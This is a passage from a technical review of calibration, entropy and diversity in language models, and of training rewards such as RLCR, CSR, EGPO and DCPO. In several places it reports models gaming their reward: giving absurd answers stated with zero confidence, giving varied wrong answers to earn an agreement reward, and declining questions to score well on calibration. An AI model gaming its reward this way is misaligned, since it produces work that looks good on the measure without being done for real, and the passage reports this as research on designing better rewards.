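The explanations became less diverse in all nine comparisons. Calibration measured from option probabilities also got worse in all nine. But calibration measured from verbalised confidence improved in six of the nine, moving in the opposite direction from diversity.

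Even for option probabilities, the link between diversity and calibration is weak. In the table, the rank correlation between loss of diversity and increase in ECE is only 0.10, and we would expect it to be higher if losing diversity caused the miscalibration. Mistral lost the most diversity on ARC-Easy, where its ECE rose by just 0.018. It seems more likely that instruction tuning affected diversity and calibration for separate reasons.

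The Llama results show why the calibration of verbalised confidence can improve or worsen when diversity falls. After tuning, diversity fell by similar amounts on ARC-Easy and MMLU, and average stated confidence rose by similar amounts, but accuracy was lower on MMLU. On ARC-Easy, accuracy was 82.2% both before and after tuning, while stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%, so the model went from badly underconfident to slightly overconfident. On MMLU, accuracy was 64.1% before tuning and 68.4% after, and stated confidence went from 16 points below accuracy to 23 points above it.

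The choice of diversity score also matters because different scores can move in opposite directions. On CommonsenseQA, Proskurina and colleagues compared explanations for questions where both versions of a model chose the same answer, after cutting the explanations to matching lengths. For Mistral, distinct-2 rose by 0.050 while 1 − Self-BLEU fell by 0.069. This can happen if each explanation repeats itself less but the five explanations resemble each other more. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) reports a similar disagreement after repeatedly training a model on its own text. In one setting, distinct-2, distinct-3 and Self-BLEU each changed by at most 0.024, but an entropy measure that reflects how many different items occur fell by 0.81 bits, while one that gives more weight to how evenly they occur rose by 0.94 bits.

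### Entropy calibration

Some researchers use "calibration" for a match between entropy and human text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study a definition that Braverman and colleagues introduced in 2020. A model $\pi$ is entropy calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{human}}\left[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\right],$$

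averaged over prompts. The left side is the model's sequence entropy, or how surprising its own text is to it on average. The right side is its log loss, or how surprising it finds human text. If the left side is larger, the model's text is more erratic than its performance on human text warrants.

Cao and colleagues derive entropy calibration from ordinary calibration. If a calibrated forecaster gives rain an average probability of 30%, it should rain on 30% of days. Entropy calibration likewise compares the expected average log loss with the actual average.

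Entropy calibration is measured against human text, not correct answers, so a model can be entropy calibrated and wrong. Suppose 70% of people answer a question with the same misconception and 30% answer correctly. If a model reproduces these shares, its entropy and its log loss on the human answers are both 0.61 nats, so it is perfectly entropy calibrated. But if confidence is measured by agreement among the model's samples, its confidence in the misconception is 70%.

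Entropy calibration doesn't guarantee good text. A model that gives every token in a vocabulary of 150,000 the same probability has an entropy of 11.9 nats per token. Its log loss is also 11.9 nats per token on any text, so it is perfectly entropy calibrated even though it generates random tokens. That is why Cao and colleagues want to match entropy to log loss without letting log loss rise.

They measured both quantities for four families of models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, stories and code. The base models had too much entropy, and the excess grew as the text got longer. One likely reason is that errors build up from token to token, as Jiang and colleagues suggested for their exploded model. By the paper's estimates, making a model ten times as large reduces calibration error by only about 11% on ordinary text, but by about half on code.

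Lowering the temperature or instruction-tuning the model reduced the excess entropy, but both raised log loss. Cao and colleagues use log loss to measure diversity, because a model can keep it low only by giving reasonable probability to everything people write. Making unlikely tokens less likely removes some errors along with some unusual but good phrasing. So in these experiments, entropy calibration improved as diversity fell, until some of the largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy.

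Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off is avoidable in theory. Their procedure looks ahead from each candidate token $v$ and adjusts its probability to

$$\tilde\pi(v \mid s_t) \propto \exp\bigl((1+\alpha_t)\log \pi(v \mid s_t) - \alpha_t F(s_t, v)\bigr),$$

where $F(s_t, v)$ is the predicted entropy of the rest of the response if the model chooses $v$, and $\alpha_t$ is whatever value gives the lowest log loss on human text. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, but one leads to text with 100 nats of entropy and the other to text with 103. With $\alpha_t = 0.1$, their probabilities become 57% and 43%. Lowering the temperature would have left both at 50%. The procedure can therefore hold back a token that tends to derail the text without holding back one that is merely unusual.

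The proof assumes that another model can learn to predict future entropy accurately. If it can, entropy ends up close to log loss, and log loss is no higher than before. But the procedure needs a separate predictor for each position and each candidate token, so a 1,000-token response with a vocabulary of 150,000 would need 150 million. Cao and colleagues call the procedure impractical and present it as evidence that better methods may exist.

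### Order and shape calibration

Base models may have too much entropy over long texts, but models also often give too little variety when a request has many good responses. When Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city, it nearly always answered "Valparaíso, Chile". They trace this kind of failure to two properties of next-token probabilities, which they studied across 14 models:

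- Order calibration means that every valid token, one that can still lead to a valid response, is at least as likely as every invalid token.
- Shape calibration means that each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid responses it can lead to. If a model has to name a random US state, "New" should have a probability of 8%, because four of the fifty states begin with it.

Order calibration fails in open-ended writing. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B had to continue a story that began with "In". The token "Darth", ranked 35,007th by likelihood, led to a story that a language model judged excellent. The token "eeded", ranked 208th, led to "Ineeded to write a story, so I did." A rule that keeps only the most likely tokens can't keep "Darth" without also keeping "eeded". The judge's labels are approximate, since they agreed with human labels about 81% of the time.

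Shape calibration failed even on the simpler task of naming a state, where probability was heavily concentrated on a few states. Raising the temperature spread the probability somewhat more evenly, but a substantial share moved to invalid outputs before the states became close to equally likely.

Suppose a model has to write a random digit. It gives one digit a probability of 90%, the other nine digits share 10%, and 150,000 invalid tokens have a probability of one in a billion each, or 0.015% together. At a temperature of 2, the invalid tokens together have 71% of the probability, while the most likely digit is still nine times as likely as any other digit. Each invalid token remains very unlikely, but there are so many that together they get most of the probability before the digits become equally likely.

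Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tried a cutoff based on how many tokens are valid at each step, but not on which ones. When Llama-3.1-8B named states, this cutoff gave perfect validity and diversity, so the valid tokens must already have ranked above the invalid ones. When a model had to write several digits that satisfied a condition on their sum, the cutoff did not give perfect scores, so the ranking was wrong too.

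Losses of diversity at each step compound over a long response. Under simplifying assumptions, Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if a model relies on temperature alone and almost never writes anything invalid, each step with a real choice at least halves its diversity. After ten such steps, the effective number of different responses is at most about 0.1% of the number of valid ones.

They say their use of "calibration" isn't directly related to confidence calibration. The two differ on questions with one right answer, where shape calibration requires the model to put all its probability on that answer. A model that gives one answer 60% and another 40%, when those answers are right at exactly those rates, has well-calibrated confidence but doesn't meet the requirement for shape calibration. Order calibration is closer to discrimination, since both concern whether good outputs rank above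 bad ones.

### One right answer or many good ones

High entropy means something different when a request has many good responses. "What is the fastest land animal?" has one right answer, while "Name a land animal" has many. If a model names twenty animals equally often for both prompts, its answer entropy is about 3 nats each time. That suggests uncertainty about the fastest animal, but for the second prompt the model may still assign a high probability to each of the twenty being correct. Confidence measured by agreement among samples would be only 5% for each animal, even though every response to the second prompt is correct.

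These two prompts come from *Generation Space Size* by Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), who argue that models produce both too little variety on creative requests and too many different wrong answers on factual ones. Raising entropy on every prompt would help with the first problem and make the second worse.

Yu, Jabbar and colleagues tested whether common scores can distinguish the two kinds of request. They built 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one prompt clearly allows more good responses than the other, and checked how often each score was higher for that prompt. Averaged over five small models, this happened in 50% of pairs for length-normalised entropy, the same as guessing, and in 52% for semantic entropy. The best score, which measures how widely the meanings of the samples spread, reached 65%. The models' behaviour may partly explain these low results, because a model that always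 names the same animal has low entropy however many animals it could have named.

Ambiguous questions make entropy even harder to interpret. If someone asks who won the cup without saying which one, a model may give different answers because it has understood the question in different ways, or because it doesn't know who won. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) warns that estimates of ambiguity based on varied answers can mistakenly pick up the model's lack of knowledge. Yu, Jabbar and colleagues found that semantic entropy was significantly higher on ambiguous prompts for only two of their five models, and length-normalised entropy was significantly lower for three of the five.

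## Which training signals tie uncertainty to correctness?

A training signal ties uncertainty to correctness if it depends jointly on how confident the model was and whether it was right. An entropy bonus depends only on the model's probabilities, and RLVR's reward depends only on the outcome, so adding them doesn't produce a joint signal. Several methods use a joint signal and greatly reduce calibration error, though for some of them the optimal policy still isn't calibrated.

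### RLCR

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of its uncertainty and then states a confidence $q$. Its reward is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the usual RLVR reward, and the second subtracts the Brier score, a proper scoring rule.

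Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.6, it earns 0.84 when the answer is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. Stating 0.9 would lower the average to 0.27, and stating 1.0 would lower it to 0.20. Understating doesn't help either, since 0.3 also gives 0.27. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

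$$p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model therefore always does best to state $p$ as its confidence. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, it also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

The correctness term is necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score of 0 by giving an absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0, while an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, stated with 60% confidence, would average −0.24. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models trained only on a calibration score may learn to give such absurd answers. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score brings the problem back even with the correctness term, because the 60% answer then averages −0.07 and the absurd one still gets 0. Damani and colleagues show that the method works with any bounded proper scoring rule.

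Qwen2.5-7B was trained on HotpotQA and, separately, on mathematics. In two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions, one or both of the paragraphs containing the necessary facts were removed, so uncertainty was often justified.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, RLVR → RLCR | ECE before training | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLVR → RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
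| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

RLCR cut ECE by more than 90% on HotpotQA and by more than 60% on mathematics, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than from the written uncertainty analysis. When Damani and colleagues prompted the RLVR model to write the same kind of analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

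Reinforcement learning may matter less for calibration than the correctness labels. Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of the RLVR model's answers were right. Its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA. On mathematics, its ECE matched RLCR's at 0.10, and its AUROC was higher, at 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR did better on datasets outside the training domain and doesn't need a second model.

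### Turning entropy into a probability

Entropy can be a good basis for a confidence estimate once labels show how it relates to accuracy. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* trains a model in three stages to state such an estimate.

In the first stage, the program samples several responses to each training question and converts each response into a vector representing its meaning. It then computes an entropy from the similarities between the vectors. The entropy is zero if all the vectors are identical, and 0.69 nats if they form two equal groups with zero similarity between them.

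The second stage uses labels. Platt scaling converts the entropy $s$ into a probability of error,

$$u = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(As+B)}},$$

where the program fits $A$ and $B$ to questions with known answers. Models A and B from the first section had the same entropy, but Platt scaling would map it to a 20% chance of error for A and a 50% chance for B.

In the third stage, the model learns to state this probability for an answer it has already given. Its reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between the stated and target values, with differences below 0.05 counting as 0.05. This reward would encourage overconfidence if the target were a right-or-wrong outcome, but the target is a fixed probability, so the model does best by stating it. The training adds a small set of weights that a program can switch on after the model has answered, so the answers don't change.

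Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's ECE fell from 42.0% to 7.2% on trivia and web-search questions, and from 32.2% to 3.2% on GSM8K, which was not part of the training. In the same paper, a version trained with a Brier reward based directly on whether each answer was right had an ECE of 15.7% in the training domain. Its ECE on GSM8K was 33.3%, no better than before training. It ranked answers slightly better in the training domain, though, with an AUROC of 83.4% against 81.5%.

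The difference in ranking may come from information the targets leave out. The entropy target is set per question, so a right and a wrong answer to the same question get the same value. It is also low for questions that the model always gets wrong in the same way. Platt scaling can correct for the average rate of such errors, but it can't identify individual ones. A Brier reward uses the outcome of each answer, so the model can learn to recognise some of these errors if it has other information about them. The paper tested only one model, so the calibration advantage it reports may not hold for others.

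### Rewarding agreement among samples

Yu, Niu and colleagues' method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), trains agreement among sampled answers instead of a stated number. It compares the meaning of each response with the others in its group. The reward for a correct response is the share of other responses that agree with it, and the reward for a wrong one is the share that disagree. CSR multiplies this reward by a weight $\lambda$, which rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training, and adds the usual reward for correctness. This should make correct answers agree with each other more and wrong answers vary more.

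The correctness reward is essential, as it is in RLCR. When Yu, Niu and colleagues trained a Llama model on agreement alone, accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 examples, because a model can earn the agreement reward by giving a different wrong answer every time.

The evaluation used semantic entropy to measure confidence after training, and averaged the results over HotpotQA and three question sets outside the training domain. For RLCR, it used the model's stated confidence instead.

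| Model | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CSR | AUROC, RLVR | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.186 | 0.163 | 0.108 | 0.767 | 0.702 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.258 | 0.199 | 0.111 | 0.782 | 0.703 | 0.868 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.206 | 0.184 | 0.130 | 0.748 | 0.675 | 0.805 |

CSR improved both measures on all three models, and its average accuracy stayed within 2 points of RLVR's. Results were nearly the same with four other ways of measuring agreement, and CSR did better than RLVR in every comparison.

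The comparison with RLCR is less fair. For models measured by agreement, Yu, Niu and colleagues count a question as correct for AUROC if at least half of its samples are right. A question with little agreement can't meet that condition, so agreement predicts the outcome partly by definition. For RLCR, they check a single answer.

CSR's reward is also not a proper scoring rule for agreement. In the two-answer example, suppose A is right. Each sample of A receives the share of samples that agree with it, and each sample of B receives the share that disagree with it, so both receive A's share. The average agreement reward therefore equals the model's accuracy, and the policy that maximizes it always gives the answer more likely to be right. Agreement would then be 100% even if that answer had only a 60% chance of being right.

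The reward works better when there are many possible answers and none is likely. Suppose one answer has a 40% chance of being right and six others have 10% each. With $\lambda = 1$, and ignoring GRPO's rescaling, the best policy gives each answer with a probability equal to its chance of being right. The exact match is a coincidence of these numbers, but the best policy always spreads its probability across more than one answer if none has a chance above 50%. Many questions in these experiments were probably of this kind, since the models were right on only about 20% to 70% of them, depending on the dataset.

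The increasing weight can also lower accuracy on hard questions. Suppose one of eight samples is right and the seven wrong ones all differ. At $\lambda = 1.2$, the right sample receives 1 and each wrong one receives 1.2, so the update makes the right answer less likely. This may be one reason why the Llama model reached only 27.0% accuracy on HotpotQA with CSR, compared with 30.8% with plain RLVR.

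### EGPO

EGPO (entropy-guided policy optimisation), which Zhao, Yang and colleagues describe as "metacognitive entropy calibration", weights responses using both entropy and correctness. Each response's weight is the average entropy of its group divided by its own entropy, limited to between 0.8 and 2. EGPO then raises any weight below 1 to 1 for correct responses and lowers any weight above 1 to 1 for wrong ones.

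Suppose two correct responses have entropies of 0.05 and 0.15 nats, and so do two wrong ones, so the average is 0.10. The confident correct response gets a weight of 2, the uncertain correct one gets 1, the confident wrong one gets 1, and the uncertain wrong one gets 0.8. A confident error therefore gets the same correction as in plain GRPO, whereas ACE and SCARL correct confident errors more strongly.

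The one exception is a group in which every response is wrong. GRPO provides no training signal for such a group, whereas EGPO makes all of its responses less likely, with a smaller decrease for the uncertain ones. This could reduce errors that the model makes every time.

EGPO targets accuracy, and Zhao, Yang and colleagues report gains on most benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 84.6% on MATH500 with EGPO, compared with 80.8% with GRPO. Some of the smaller gains are hard to distinguish from noise, because they report both 74.0% and 76.4% on MATH500 for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model.

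There is less evidence about confidence. After EGPO training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's wrong responses had an average entropy of 0.129 nats and its right ones 0.080. The gap of 0.048 is more than four times the 0.011 gap under GRPO, so entropy may separate right answers from wrong ones better, depending on how much it varies within each group. But the paper doesn't compare the trained models' AUROC or report ECE or Brier scores. The averages imply a typical token probability of about 0.92 in right responses and 0.88 in wrong ones, but nothing links either number to the model's chance of being right. EGPO seems to improve accuracy and perhaps discrimination, but its effect on calibration is unknown.

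### DCPO and the gradient conflict

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that accuracy and calibration interfere with each other when a single reward trains both. It proposes DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation), in which the model answers and then states a confidence, as in RLCR. But the reward for correctness updates only the reasoning and answer tokens, and a separate reward updates only the confidence tokens.

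The argument for separating the calibration and accuracy objectives rests on a proof about their gradients, the directions of change that improve each objective fastest. If a model is overconfident but its more confident responses are right more often, it can lower its average confidence by producing fewer of them, which also lowers its accuracy. The paper concludes that the gradient for calibration points partly against the gradient for accuracy.

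The proof leaves out a term, however. It defines the calibration target as the model's current accuracy, but treats this target as fixed when it calculates the gradient. Let $c$ be average confidence, $t$ accuracy, and $d$ the average confidence of right responses minus that of wrong ones. If calibration error is $(c-t)^2$, the full calculation gives the inner product of the two gradients as

$$2(c-t)\,t(1-t)\,(1-d).$$

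This is positive for any overconfident model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the two gradients agree. Suppose right responses have an average confidence of 0.82 and wrong ones 0.78. Shifting one percentage point of probability from wrong responses to right ones raises accuracy by one point but average confidence by only 0.04 points, so the gap between them narrows. The gradients conflict only if training holds the target fixed during the update.

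RLCR could still lower accuracy for another reason. With a stated confidence of $q$, a right answer earns $2q$ more reward than a wrong one. That difference is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.2 at 0.1, so the model has the least incentive to be right on questions where its stated confidence is low. GRPO partly offsets this by rescaling rewards within each group.

The experiments give separate evidence that decoupling helps. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B.

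| Method | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Probability of the response | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO without decoupling | Stated | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO's calibration is only slightly better than RLCR's, and its main advantage is accuracy, which is 4.3 points higher. RLCR's lower accuracy compared with GRPO may have more than one cause, because just asking the GRPO model to state a confidence lowered its accuracy by 3 points. Two of the five benchmarks are the small AIME sets. Still, removing the decoupling from DCPO doubled its ECE and lowered its accuracy by 3.5 points, which is good evidence that decoupling matters in this setup. On three programming benchmarks, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and cut average ECE from 0.287 to 0.175.

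DCPO's confidence target is halfway between the share of correct responses in the group and the response's own outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If two of eight responses are correct, the target is 0.625 for the correct ones and 0.125 for the wrong ones. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. With only the group's share, ECE was 0.209, and with only the individual outcome it was 0.138, with accuracy 2.1 points lower.

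The reward is the negative absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and this target, although the paper's proof of calibration assumes a proper scoring rule. Suppose two of the model's eight responses are right and it can't tell which. Its real chance of being right is 0.25, but it does best by stating 0.125, the more common target. If six are right, it does best by stating 0.875 instead of 0.75. With a squared difference, it would do best by stating the average target, which is 0.25 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. The measured ECE suggests that this flaw did limited harm, perhaps because the trained model could often tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

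### The mode-collapse proposition

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* also offers a proof that RLVR causes overconfidence. The proposition is that, without an entropy bonus, any policy with the highest expected accuracy puts all its probability on a single right response.

This is false when a question has more than one right response. If two responses are right, a policy that always writes the first is 100% accurate, and so is one that writes each half the time. The paper's own proof, in its appendix, shows that any distribution over right responses is optimal. The proof arrives at a single response only because it is then restricted to the extreme points of the set of optimal policies, which are the policies that aren't mixtures of other optimal policies.

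The proposition therefore needs an extra assumption. One candidate is that only one response is right, which is implausible for a long solution that can be worded in many ways. Another is that training favours extreme points, for example by reinforcing whichever right response the model happens to sample first. That could well happen, as in the runs by GX-Chen and colleagues that settled on one of two equally rewarded numbers, but it would result from the training process, not the objective.

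Even with that assumption, the proposition doesn't show that the model is overconfident, because full confidence is justified when a model always gives a right response. The paper adds that the model would stay just as certain on similar questions where the same response is wrong. This is plausible, but the two-answer example explains overconfidence more simply, since a reward for correctness alone already favours always giving the likelier answer, even if it is right only 60% of the time.

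### Training the decision token

Yaldiz and colleagues found that the token stating the decision merely copies the conclusion of the reasoning, so they apply a calibration signal only to that token. GRPO trains the other tokens as usual. An additional loss pushes the decision's probability towards 1 if it is right, and pushes the model towards equal probabilities for all the options if it is wrong.

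Averaged over three Qwen3 models and four datasets, ECE fell from 13.3% with GRPO to 8.5%, and accuracy stayed at about 86%. The largest drop in ECE was 8.4 points, for the smallest model on CommonsenseQA. ECE also fell on both datasets that the models hadn't trained on.

The target still leaves some overconfidence. If a model has two options, is right 90% of the time and can't tell which decisions are wrong, the best probability for its chosen option under this loss is $0.9 + 0.1/2 = 0.95$. Yaldiz and colleagues chose equal probabilities because pushing the probability lower could make the model output an option that contradicts its reasoning.

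Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to output the correct option directly, had an average ECE of 6.3% and was better calibrated in nine of the twelve comparisons. It trains on the logarithmic score, so its optimum is calibrated. But models trained this way answered without reasoning first, and their average accuracy was about 3 points lower.

### Rewarding abstention

A training program can also reward a model for declining to answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) propose this in *Honesty over Accuracy*, under the name "reinforced hesitation". In a simple version, a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs a penalty $w$. Answering then has an expected reward of $p - w(1-p)$, which is positive only if

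$$p > \frac{w}{1+w}.$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer if it has more than a 50% chance of being right, and a penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%. RLVR's usual reward has no such penalty, so its threshold is zero.

The reward makes the model's decision to answer depend on how likely it is to be correct, but that decision gives much less information than a stated confidence. Answers with a 76% and a 99% chance of being correct both pass the higher threshold, and the response doesn't show which is which. The engineer also has to choose the penalty before training, whereas someone with calibrated confidences can choose a threshold afterwards.

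Yu, Niu and colleagues tested that second approach by ranking questions by confidence and accepting only the most confident answers. Averaged over all possible cutoffs, the accepted answers were more accurate with CSR than with any other method they tested, by 1.4 to 4.8 points depending on the model.

A model may also learn to decline questions when nobody intended it to. Yu, Niu and colleagues tested Rewarding Doubt, a method that trains stated confidence with a logarithmic score and has no reward for correctness. The Mistral model they trained this way declined 34.5% of HotpotQA questions. If the checker counts declining as a wrong answer, a model can get a nearly perfect calibration score by declining and stating a confidence of zero. This may be a version of the trick that Damani and colleagues warn about.

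### Transfer to new domains

None of these methods reliably gives calibrated confidence in a new domain. RLCR roughly halved ECE on other datasets compared with RLVR, but its ECE was still large, at 0.21 to 0.25. A short supervised phase before RLCR training on mathematics lowered ECE on other datasets to 0.18, but accuracy there dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%.

Even in the training domain, calibration can depend on the setup. Yu, Niu and colleagues also trained a Qwen2.5-7B model with RLCR on HotpotQA, but its ECE there was 0.24, compared with 0.03 in the original experiment. They used the instruction-tuned version and half as many training questions, and tested it without any supporting paragraphs. In the original experiment, missing paragraphs were a visible reason for doubt. A model that must rely on memory may have fewer such clues.

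The entropy-derived targets helped on GSM8K, which is encouraging, but that result covers only one model and one new dataset. CSR improved calibration over RLVR on all nine combinations of model and new dataset, though Mistral's ECE on MS MARCO, a set of web-search questions, was still 0.25. Its three new datasets also ask for short factual answers, as the training data does.

### Stated confidence and sampling

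Stated confidence doesn't have to match agreement among samples, even in a perfectly trained model. The best policy under RLCR behaves like the hypothetical model described earlier, which always gave the same answer and correctly stated 60% confidence in it.

A model should state about the same confidence each time it gives the same answer to the same question. Damani and colleagues kept a model's solution fixed, sampled several new analyses of its uncertainty, and found that the stated confidence mostly varied little. Yu, Niu and colleagues instead sampled whole responses from a Llama model trained with RLCR. The stated confidence varied widely among responses with the same meaning, and it didn't follow how many of the samples agreed. Both results can be true if stated confidence depends partly on the particular reasoning that precedes it.

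When only one answer can be right, confidences in competing answers should also add up to no more than 1. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, averaged the confidence stated for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. RLCR's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA. They were often higher on datasets outside the training domain, though still closer to 1 than RLVR's. The model could therefore state high confidence in contradictory answers across different samples.

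*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* comes closest to connecting the two kinds of confidence, because it trains a model to state a number derived from its samples. On new questions in the training domain, the stated uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the value calculated from the samples. The correlation was 0.52 with the Brier reward, even though that reward never used the samples.
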